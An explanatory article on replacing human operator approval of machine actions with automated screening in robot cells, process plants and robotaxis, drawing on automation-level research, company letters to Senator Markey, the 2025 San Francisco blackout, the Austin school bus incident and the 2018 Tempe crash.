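# Replacing operator approval of machine actions with automated screening in robots, factories and self-driving vehicles

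## What operator approval is and what can replace it

Operator approval means that a machine works out an action, then waits for a person to accept it before carrying it out. The point where it waits is the approval step. Industrial robots, process plants and driverless cars all have versions of this, usually because the people responsible for the machine want a second judgement before something moves, heats up or pulls out into traffic. A screen is an automated check that can be placed at the same point to make some or all of the person's decisions. It passes a proposed action, changes it, blocks it or sends it on to a person.

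In a robot cell, planning software computes a path for the arm to reach into a bin of parts, displays it on a monitor and holds the arm still until a technician clicks to accept. In a process plant, an optimiser (software that searches for settings that save energy or raise output) recommends raising a reactor's temperature, for example from 180 to 182 °C, and the control-room operator enters the new value or keeps the old one. A driverless taxi that reaches a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern asks a remote worker which lane the cones close. This last example comes from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the robotaxi company's account of how its staff help its cars.

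The technician and the control-room operator accept or refuse an action, while the taxi's remote worker supplies a fact and the car keeps choosing its own movements before and after the answer arrives. Remote workers' roles vary between companies, according to letters that seven developers of driverless vehicles, including Waymo, sent to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes staff at the truck developer Aurora who can only give information or advice. Motional's letter describes a process much closer to the robot cell's. When a Motional car meets odd traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends its proposed plan to an agent, who approves the plan or suggests another path.

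### Where the person stands

A person can approve each action, hold a veto for a limited time, watch the machine and intervene, or review its actions afterwards. The usual terms for these arrangements come from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* lays out ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer deciding everything and ignoring the person. Levels 5 to 7 cover most of what happens around an approval step. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7, it acts and then always informs the person.

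Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator has left the desk, every action is held up under approval but goes ahead under a veto. A veto also limits the delay, so with a window of ten seconds (an invented figure), no action waits longer than that for an answer. However, the protection a veto gives depends on how reliably the operator can read and judge each proposal within the window.

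Reviewing actions after they happen corresponds roughly to level 7. This kind of review can prevent similar actions later but can't stop the one under review, so it suits actions that someone can undo. For example, a control-room operator who disagrees with a new temperature setting can often restore the old one before the reactor has drifted far. Later review is unsuitable when a robot arm could strike a technician, because the operator can't undo the injury.

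Watching and intervening fits the ten levels badly because no individual proposal reaches the person. The machine runs, and the person has to notice without any prompt that something is going wrong. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), a chapter in a review of research needs, described the growing number of such jobs as ones with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The role is easy to confuse with approval, since both associate a named person with the machine's behaviour. Waymo rejects this role for its own staff. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) states that its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle and respond only to requests from the car.

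A single level of automation for a whole machine also doesn't show which part of the work involves a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In this model, the question about the cones is a request for help with analysis, while Motional's agent approves a choice of action. These two tasks need different automated screens. Software can check a proposed path against the known width of a lane or the position of an obstacle. To determine which lane the cones close, it needs other evidence about the cones. If it relies on the same cameras and recognition model that failed to settle the question for the car, it will probably fail too.

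Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work rather than simply replacing it. This applies to screening because once a screen handles the easy approvals, the remaining operators see fewer but harder requests.

### One action on its way through a screen

Suppose the robot arm needs to reach across a bench for a part while a technician stands nearby. The planner that recommends the movement is the proposer; in other machines the proposer might be a controller or a learned model. The planner sends its path to the screen, which estimates how close the arm would come to the technician. If the gap is wide, the screen passes the action and the arm moves at once, without an operator's click. If the path runs through the place where the technician is standing, the screen blocks it. In intermediate cases, the screen may change the action, for instance by lowering the speed,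 or it may send the proposal to a person because the rules give no clear answer, which is called an escalation.

When an action is blocked, or nobody answers an escalation, the machine needs a fallback, which is something safe to do instead. The arm stands still, and the reactor keeps its old temperature. Interiano wrote that if nobody answers an Aurora truck's request, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Fallbacks can cause problems too. Standing still is a poor fallback in the middle of a junction, where Waymo cars stopped during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

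Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring RAS operation*, built a simple version of the distance check for a cell with one robot and one operator. A neural network draws rectangular boxes around the operator and the robot in images from an overhead camera, and the software measures how far the boxes overlap. No overlap counts as safe, an overlap of up to 10 pixels as a potential risk, and anything above 10 pixels as dangerous. They call these thresholds rather conservative. Their system monitors movement already under way in order to slow the robot or warn the operator. To use the same rule at an approval step, an engineer would have to predict the boxes that the proposed path would produce. Wang and colleagues also caution that the method is not certified for industrial use and should not be a robot's only safety system.

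Any such check can produce a false pass, which lets an unsafe action through, or a false block, which stops a safe one. Wang and colleagues' camera calibration has an error of about 5 cm, so they enlarge the boxes by 5, 10 or 15 cm, depending on how much confidence they want. Larger boxes overlap sooner, which means fewer false passes but more false blocks. Wang and colleagues also discard any detection in which the network has less than 80% confidence, which raises the risk of false passes. If the network gives a real technician only 75% (an invented figure), the calculation leaves the technician out, no boxes overlap and the cell counts as safe. Wang and colleagues rely on later video frames to recover a missed object. At an approval step, it would be better to escalate a doubtful detection of a person than to discard it.

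The catch rate is the share of unsafe proposed actions that a check stops, whether the check is a person or software. On its own, this measure is easy to manipulate. The table uses invented numbers to show how four screens handle 1,000 proposed actions, 20 of them unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe actions passed | Safe actions blocked | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never blocks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
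| Always blocks | 0 | 980 | 0 |
| Escalates everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Mixed | 1 | 15 | 80 |

A screen that never blocks an action removes all the delay and is right 98% of the time, but it stops no harmful actions. Blocking every action catches all the harmful ones but prevents the machine from doing any work. If the screen escalates every action, an operator still has to approve each one, and the screen only adds a stage before that approval.

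The mixed screen blocks 15 of the 20 unsafe actions, passes one and escalates the other four to a person, along with 76 safe ones. If the person stops three of those four, screen and person together catch 18 of 20, or 90%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many the person caught when reviewing every proposal. People also make false passes. A remote agent in Michigan wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that it was not facing a school bus with active signals, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator.

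### Remote assistance and remote driving

For vehicles, the word "remote" covers two jobs. SAE International, the engineering body behind the widely used levels of driving automation, distinguishes them in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). In remote assistance, a distant person gives a driverless vehicle information or advice when some event calls for it, so that the trip can continue, but the vehicle still does all the driving. Remote driving means that a person does some or all of the driving from a distance in real time, including steering, braking and accelerating. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary based on the SAE standard, adds that a remote driver has the authority to overrule the automated system's control of the vehicle's motion.

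The same manoeuvre can involve either remote driving or remote assistance. In an example from SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), a person who drives a vehicle through a passing manoeuvre from afar is a remote driver, while one who instructs the vehicle to pass on its own is a remote assistant.

Some companies have tools that come close to the boundary between remote assistance and remote driving. Tesla wrote in its letter to Markey that staff can take direct control as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and never exceeding 10 mph. Waymo's letter describes a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, the company had used it only in training. BSI (2023), the UK standards body, uses a broader definition of a remote driver, which includes a person who only monitors the road with a view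 to immediate, safety-critical intervention.

Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher, doubts that the label "assistance" settles much. Waymo describes an agent's reply as just one additional input, and Koopman responds in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a computer. His point applies when the car acts on the reply without being able to check it, but the reply matters less when the car can check. Motional already backs up the person's approval with an automated check. Its cars test even an approved plan against their surroundings at the moment of execution, and its letter states that they will not proceed if an object is in the path.

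The distinction also limits what a screen can replace. Remote assistance produces separate questions and proposals, and an automated check could answer or pass each one. Remote driving is continuous steering and braking with no proposal to approve, so only a better automated driver can take it over. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office that draws on the seven companies' replies, found that remote staff generally provide guidance, approvals or clarifications and do not control steering, braking or acceleration. Most of their work is therefore at least a candidate for screening.

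An automated screen should replace an operator's approval only if it removes enough delay, counting the time escalated actions still wait for a person, and protects people and equipment as well as the operator did. Comparing their protection requires measuring the share of unsafe actions that each one catches.

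## Measuring the delay that operator approval adds

The delay at an approval step begins when the machine has a proposal ready and ends when it starts the approved action. Part of the delay is transmission, the time the request takes to reach the operator and the answer takes to return. The request may also wait for a free operator, who then has to read the situation and decide. The last part is execution, the time the machine needs to act on the answer.

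Suppose a robot arm requests approval from a technician who looks after several robot cells (the times here are invented). Transmission takes 0.1 seconds, the request waits 12 seconds while the technician finishes at another cell, reading the planned path takes 5 seconds, and deciding takes 2.9. Approval therefore takes 20 seconds, and the arm moves a second later. A faster network could save at most 0.1 seconds, while a second technician could remove most of the 12-second wait. Automated screening inside the cell could save nearly all of the 20 seconds, but the arm would still take a second to start moving.

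To find these times, an engineer can have the software record when the planner finishes, when the request reaches the operator's monitor, when the operator opens it, when the answer goes back and when the machine moves. These records combine reading and deciding into one interval, because no click marks when the operator stops reading and starts deciding. Motional keeps similar records of its remote agents. The performance measures listed in its letter to Markey include the time to connect a request and the time to resolve it.

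Approval times for robotaxis don't apply to a warehouse or a process plant, where the operator may be standing a few steps from the machine or busy with alarms. Each site has to time its own approvals, on both ordinary and bad days.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies for the average and worst delay between a vehicle's request and when a person starts handling it, and between the person's answer and the vehicle's response. His office collected the figures from the letters and later correspondence. Most of them cover only transmission. A dash in the table marks a figure the office did not report.

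| Company | Usual one-way transmission | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | – |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms (median) | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

None of these figures exceeds half a second, and transmission is usually the smallest part of the delay in remote assistance. Waymo's letter separates transmission time from the time needed to assign a request, review it and respond. The company says the whole exchange, including transmission both ways, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If that meant ten seconds (a figure chosen for illustration), transmission would account for 3% of the delay from a US centre and 5% from the Philippines.

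Markey's office argues that every millisecond can count. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph covers about 4 metres in that time, while the remote driver steers by an old picture. The office also acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. When an agent tells a stopped car which lane the cones close, a delay of a third of a second usually does no harm. An outdated picture could still lead to a wrong answer, and the office raises the possibility that this happened in the school bus error in Austin.

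All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles send requests for help, so nobody outside them can work out the total delay. Motional came closest by breaking down its remote interactions by type. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of them in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These percentages don't show how often Motional's cars send requests, because the total could have risen even as that share fell.

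Waymo considers the raw number of requests immaterial because its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent answers. A car that keeps driving and resolves its own request loses no time. Only a car that stands still until the agent replies is at an approval step, and its delay is the full time it waits for the reply. An average that mixes the two kinds of request can make approval look faster than it is for the cars that have to wait.

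In February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. The fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 by September, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). With the same 70 agents, that would be 57 cars each. For some requests, there are more cars per available agent, because Waymo's agents answer only the types they are certified for, and a US team handles all the most complex ones.

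### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive reported that Pacific Gas and Electric, the local utility, first saw a significant outage at 1:09 pm, and that the outage peaked about two hours later, when some 130,000 customers had no power.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote agent that it can cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these confirmations out of caution early in its deployment, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which it wrote in the days after a power outage. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage.

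Waymo (2026) gave a fuller timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area. For the first few hours, they had no notable trouble at dark junctions. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume and agents took longer to respond. Some cars stood at the junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park its cars or call them back to depots.

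Nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Sam Cooper said the company had not paused immediately because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations. His colleague Chinmay Jain attributed the surge to the growing number of dark traffic signals that cars encountered as the evening went on, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

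The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the blackout area, an average of almost two per car. In more than 96% of them the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it manually. Waymo cautions that the total may include stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion or another vehicle in the way. The total also counts stops rather than cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area.

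SFCTA counted at least 63 manual retrievals. It also reported that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff trying to get cars moved called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline at a regulatory conference in January, citing trade secrets. The company released the stoppage figures three weeks later. At the March hearing, it still declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

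Accounts of the cause also differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G mobile network failed. In its filing and testimony, Waymo described a backlog of requests that did reach its agents. Waymo's version fits the timing better, since the cars crossed dark junctions for hours before response times lengthened. However, the company is describing its own failure. The remedy depends on which account is right, because extra agents can shorten a backlog but can't help a car that has no connection.

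Waymo's remedy has two main parts. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase, so managers can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they request fewer confirmations and make more of the decisions at dark junctions themselves. Waymo's accounts of the outage don't give the share of confirmation requests in which an agent told a car not to cross, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the city loses with the shorter wait.

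The company's critics disagree about what went wrong. Philip Koopman described an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025), rather than a software failure in the cars. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Cummings also wants the federal government to make sure that companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, instead blamed regulators. He told CBS News that they had caused the problem by requiring a mobile connection, and that the cars could have pulled over without one. His argument supports letting cars take a safe action without waiting for a human answer, but it doesn't explain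 why cars with a working connection waited so long.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, speculated that poor systems for sorting, queuing and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone. He also noticed in images from that day that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require freeing particular cars first. A system that treats each request separately may assign an agent to a car at the back while the one in front is still waiting.

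After gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for driverless vehicles during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reported on proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

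### How a small shortage becomes a long wait

In an invented example, 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 70 ÷ 30 ≈ 2.33 requests a second. A fleet of 3,000 cars produces one request a second if each car sends one about every 50 minutes. At that rate, about 30 agents are busy at any moment, and a new request hardly waits.

Now suppose that a blackout raises the rate to 3 requests a second. The agents can answer only 2.33 a second, so the queue grows by 0.67 requests a second and reaches 1,200 after half an hour. A new request then has to wait for the agents to answer all of these, which takes 1,200 ÷ 2.33 = 514 seconds, or about 8.6 minutes. The agents still spend 30 seconds on each request, so a manager who looked only at handling time would miss the delay.

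Twenty more agents would have been enough to keep up, since 90 agents can answer 3 requests a second. The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests drop back to one a second after half an hour, the queue shrinks by 1.33 requests a second and takes another 15 minutes to clear.

A real fleet would differ from this calculation in several ways. A car that is already waiting sends no new request, so the queue can't grow longer than the number of cars, but it is a problem well before then, since 1,200 waiting cars are already 40% of the fleet. Some cars will resolve their own questions while they wait, which shortens the queue only if the software removes their requests. Otherwise agents spend 30 seconds on each question that no longer needs an answer. Stopped cars can also block other cars, which then ask for help getting past.

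Besides adding agents, a company can reduce new requests. Zoox wrote to Markey that it monitors its remote staff's workload in real time. When they are overloaded, it can take robotaxis out of service, bring in more staff or move work to another centre. In the invented blackout, withdrawing a third of the cars at the start would have cut the rate from 3 requests a second to 2, preventing a lasting backlog.

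### How much delay a screen removes

If a screen checks every proposal before anyone else sees it and escalates some of them, the average delay before an answer is:

average delay = screen time + (escalated share × operator time)

Operator time here includes transmission and any wait for a free operator. It was 20 seconds in the robot cell from the start of this section. Suppose, for illustration, that a screen takes 0.05 seconds per proposal and sends 10% of proposals to the operator. The average delay becomes 0.05 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.05 seconds. At 600 proposals a day, the arm's total daily waiting time falls from 3 hours 20 minutes to about 20 minutes.

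Hardly any proposals wait close to the average of 2.05 seconds. Nine out of ten get an answer in 0.05 seconds, and the tenth, which is escalated, still takes the full 20 seconds on top of the screen's own time. The wait that 95% of proposals stay within doesn't improve, because it falls among the escalated cases.

The operator time can also change once the screen is running. The technician is free more often, so the 12-second wait shrinks, but the remaining requests are harder and may take longer to read and decide. If operator time rose to 40 seconds, the average delay would be 4.05 seconds, far below the original 20 but twice the forecast. The engineer therefore has to time the escalated cases again after installing the screen.

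The same screen would prevent the backlog in the invented robotaxi queue as long as it could keep deciding most requests itself. At 3 requests a second, it would escalate only 0.3 a second, enough work for nine agents. But a blackout that disrupts the car can also remove the evidence the screen relies on. If the screen escalated 80% of requests, agents would receive 2.4 a second, slightly more than the 2.33 they can answer, and the backlog would return. It would grow slowly, reaching 120 requests after half an hour, when a new request would wait about 51 seconds.

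That mild result depends on the company keeping all 70 agents. On a normal day, when one request arrives each second and the screen escalates 10% of them, three agents are enough, so a manager might think 20 is generous. Twenty agents can answer 0.67 requests a second. If 2.4 arrive each second, 1,040 are waiting after ten minutes, and a new request will wait 26 minutes. A company that cuts its remote staff because a screen works well can therefore have longer waits in an emergency than it had before it introduced the screen. It should base the number of agents on the largest share of requests that the screen might plausibly escalate at once.

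### Delay that endangers people and delay that costs money

A 20-second wait for approval can be harmless or dangerous, depending on the machine and the proposed action. When the robot arm or the reactor waits for approval of a routine change, its owner loses only a little output or energy. But when the proposal is to cool an overheating reactor, the temperature keeps rising while the operator reads it. The engineer has to ask what happens to people and equipment during the wait.

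When waiting only costs money, the loss is the average delay multiplied by the number of proposals, and the formula above shows how much of it a screen could recover. The average is a poor guide if waiting can hurt someone. Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" may well be accurate over a year, but it doesn't reveal an ambulance held up for 40 minutes. For dangerous delays, the engineer should measure the longest waits, record where the machine stood during them, and include the days when many machines send operators the same question at once.

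Waymo says its cars avoid collisions without help from remote agents, so a split-second delay in an agent's response should not cause a crash. A delay of minutes can still be dangerous, because a stationary car can keep a fire engine from reaching a fire.

Smith argues that a pause in a live traffic lane shouldn't count as a proper fallback. He places a car at level 4 on the SAE scale, where the automated system handles its own fallback, if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stopping place while it waits. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he considers level 3, which relies on a person to take over, arguably the better label.

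A time limit on escalations can turn a dangerous wait into one that only costs money. Waymo's cars can look for a place to pull over when they lose their connection, but in December some stood at junctions with a working connection, waiting for a late answer. A car could treat a late answer like a lost connection and pull over after, say, 30 seconds (an invented figure). The limit has to be short enough for the car to reach the kerb before other stopped cars can block its way.

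## Measuring how many unsafe actions operators catch

An operator who approves every proposal within seconds may be judging each one well or clicking without looking. Response times alone can't show which, and neither can an accident-free record, because nearly all the approved proposals were safe anyway. A company that assumes its operators catch every unsafe action will reject any automated screen that lets even one through. If it assumes they catch very few, it may remove a check that was preventing injuries.

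Ordinary records rarely show how many unsafe proposals operators catch. Logs record refusals, but an unsafe proposal that an operator approves looks like any other approval unless it causes visible harm or someone else happens to record it. Koopman pointed out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses came mainly from Austin because the buses there carry enforcement cameras. In Atlanta, the reports depended on observers seeing a violation as it happened. A factory without a similar independent record would know how many proposals its technicians refused, but not how many they should have refused.

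Unsafe proposals are also too rare for a company to measure how many a technician catches by waiting for them to occur. If one proposal in 10,000 were unsafe (an invented rate) and a technician reviewed 600 a day, an unsafe one would arrive about every 17 working days, and collecting 60 would take about 1,000 working days. By then the company would probably have changed the planner, the display or the technician.

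### Why operators miss unsafe proposals

People who work with a machine that is nearly always right learn to check it less. Psychologists describe this with two overlapping terms. Complacency means checking the automation less than the situation requires, and automation bias means accepting its output instead of looking for other evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, affects experts as well as beginners, and isn't cured by simple practice. They also concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. A company therefore can't assume that warning operators to stay alert, or adding a second approver, will raise a low catch rate.

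Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a flight-simulator experiment in which Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested how well people catch a computer's errors after being warned that it can be wrong. Half of the 80 student volunteers flew with a computer aid and half with instruments alone. The researchers told everyone that the instruments were completely reliable, and told those with the aid that it was very good but could be wrong. Volunteers with the aid still missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, they followed it 65% of the time.

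Those rates come from students using a simple simulator, so they can't be used to estimate a trained technician's rates. The comparison between the group with a decision aid and the group without one matters more. *Automation*, which compared the two groups on the same events, attributes the missed events to having the aid rather than to a general tendency towards complacency. It also found that people with the aid did modestly better on events where the aid made no error. An aid like this can therefore improve an operator's average performance while making the operator worse at noticing when the machine is wrong, which is the purpose of an approval step.

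Operators are more likely to miss unsafe actions when those actions are rare. A technician who has checked for a month without finding a bad path has learned that looking makes no difference, and has less reason to continue than one who finds a bad path every hour. Attention also falls during long stretches of similar proposals. Time pressure reduces checking further, because accepting proposals is the quickest way to shorten a queue of stopped machines.

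An attentive operator with plenty of time can still miss an unsafe action if the display leaves out the fact that makes it unsafe. Suppose a technician sees a robot's planned path drawn over a two-minute-old picture of the bench. If a colleague has since put a hand-held drill in the way, the path will still look clear, however carefully the technician studies the display.

### Pilots who had to consent

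Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, put 30 Boeing 757 pilots in the position of an approving operator. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The aircraft's automation proposed actions that the pilots could disallow, and every descent contained a conflict for them to find. The conflict was either an instruction with goals that couldn't all be met or a sound instruction that the automation tried to carry out incorrectly.

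The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the proposed action go ahead. They did particularly badly when the automation carried out a sound instruction wrongly, and worst when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blamed both poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next.

An operator who checks a proposal against expectations looks for the things that ought to be there, and so can miss an extra action they didn't expect. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives the example of some flight management computers, which delete the altitude limits for the approach when a pilot changes the landing runway. They do this because the old limits may not suit the new runway, but pilots don't expect the deletion and often don't check for it.

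Olson also cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page containing evidence of an error still missed it, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* likewise concludes from a case study of aircraft that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

In a robot cell, the equivalent would be a planner that proposes a new path and also raises the arm's speed to keep to schedule. A technician who expects only a new path will check that and may miss the speed change. The display should therefore list everything that differs from the last approved movement, with the speed change as prominent as the path. An engineer who finds a low catch rate should try this before concluding that operators can't catch unsafe actions, since a better display may cost less than automated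 screening.

### Approval compared with a veto

Given these weaknesses in approval, a veto might work no worse, and it limits the delay. The experiments that compare the two directly are small and disagree. Most put one person in charge of several simulated drones. Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* summarises two such studies by Ruff and colleagues, with up to four drones. In the first, approval produced better performance and a better grasp of the situation than either manual control or a veto. In the second, approval and a veto produced the same results.

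Cummings and Mitchell then ran their own experiment. Twelve people, most of them students or military personnel, each supervised four armed drones with a schedule of targets to strike. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation:

- a table of times and targets
- the same information drawn as a coloured timeline
- a timeline that also predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes to relieve them
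- a timeline with a veto, where the computer armed and fired by itself unless the operator stopped it within a window of up to 30 seconds

Each operator flew one session with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. In the quieter session, the level of automation did not significantly affect scores. In the busier one, the group with recommendations did worst. Cummings and Mitchell regard that level as the closest of the four to operator approval. Operators in this group kept asking for later strike times to relieve the predicted busy periods, and the requests added to their workload. The display highlighted a bottleneck 15 minutes away as strongly as one that was nearly certain, and under pressure the operators treated the two as equally likely. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that display than against asking people for approval.

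The experiment also measured something close to a catch rate. Occasionally, a chat message cancelled a target, and the operator had to make sure that no drone fired on it. Each operator nominally had three chances to fail at this in the busy session and two in the quiet one, or about 36 and 24 for the whole group. Operators destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busy session (roughly 19%) and one in the quiet session (roughly 4%), although the true number of chances varied with how well each person had steered the drones.

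The veto and fully manual groups made more of these mistakes than the other two, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cummings and Mitchell still suspect automation bias in the veto group, because its operators scored highest on questions about what was happening during the session yet let the computer fire on cancelled targets. They advise against a veto where a wrong action would have very serious consequences, such as releasing a weapon. This is a reasonable precaution, but groups of three are too small to show that a veto causes more mistakes. The evidence for an effect of workload is stronger, since all 12 people experienced both sessions.

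A veto also creates a timing problem. Dekker and Woods studied this problem in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* by having air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers work through a proposed future system. In that system, aircraft choose more of their own paths and the controller handles exceptions. A controller who steps in early has little evidence that anything is wrong, but waiting for better evidence may leave too little time to act. An operator with a ten-second veto over a reactor change whose effects take ten minutes to appear faces the same problem.

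These experiments indicate that a catch rate should be recorded together with how busy the operator was, how much time they had and what the display showed. They don't provide a catch rate that engineers could apply to a factory or a robotaxi fleet.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has no central divider, and the weather was clear and dry. NTSB investigators used video to establish what happened next.

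An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and nobody crashed.

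The car was right to wait, and it would have done nothing unsafe if it had stayed there until the bus pulled away. The human agent's answer led it to proceed. A catch rate that counts only the unsafe proposals an agent stops would miss this error, because the car had stopped and asked rather than proposing to pass the bus. For machines that work like this, the engineer also has to count how often a person releases a machine that was right to wait.

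Suppose cars stop and send agents this question 1,000 times, waiting is correct in 50 of those cases, and agents answer those 50 correctly 98% of the time (all invented figures). The agents then cause one illegal pass. Cars that always waited would cause none, but they would stand still needlessly 950 times. The agents here mostly save time, and removing them could reduce safety only in other cases, such as when a needless stop blocks an ambulance.

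Investigators have not determined a probable cause of the Austin error. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further in its headline than the investigators did in their account, which they labelled preliminary. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The preliminary account doesn't describe what the agent could see. Training or a second opinion might be the remedy if the flashing lights were visible on the agent's monitor, but a more careful agent would have made the same mistake if the picture was too small, too dark or out of date.

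The agent's answer also can't explain all of the incidents. The NTSB opened its investigation after reports that Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses in Austin more than 20 times during the school year, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. The company has since been working with the school district to test the buses' lights and stop arms.

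### The crash in Tempe

In Tempe, Arizona, Uber had an operator sit behind the wheel of a self-driving test car to watch the road and take over if necessary. The operator received no proposed actions to approve. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road.

The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before braking to prevent false alarms from causing hard stops. During the pause, the system checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to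 take over. The pause ended 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car sounded an alert and began to slow. The operator had looked back at the road about a second before the impact and took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before it.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

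Uber used the pause to reduce false blocks and relied on the operator to catch the resulting false passes. That could work only if the operator was watching and could react within about a second. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a personal phone throughout the trip. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cameras that recorded its operators, so it could have measured how often they looked away before it depended on them, but it rarely reviewed the recordings. Some months before the crash, it had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

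### Planting unsafe proposals

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to send operators unsafe proposals that can't take effect and count how many they stop. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends considering this for software agents in banks, using planted proposals that are materially wrong but harmless and are intercepted before execution. The paper is a draft proposal and reports no results from such a test.

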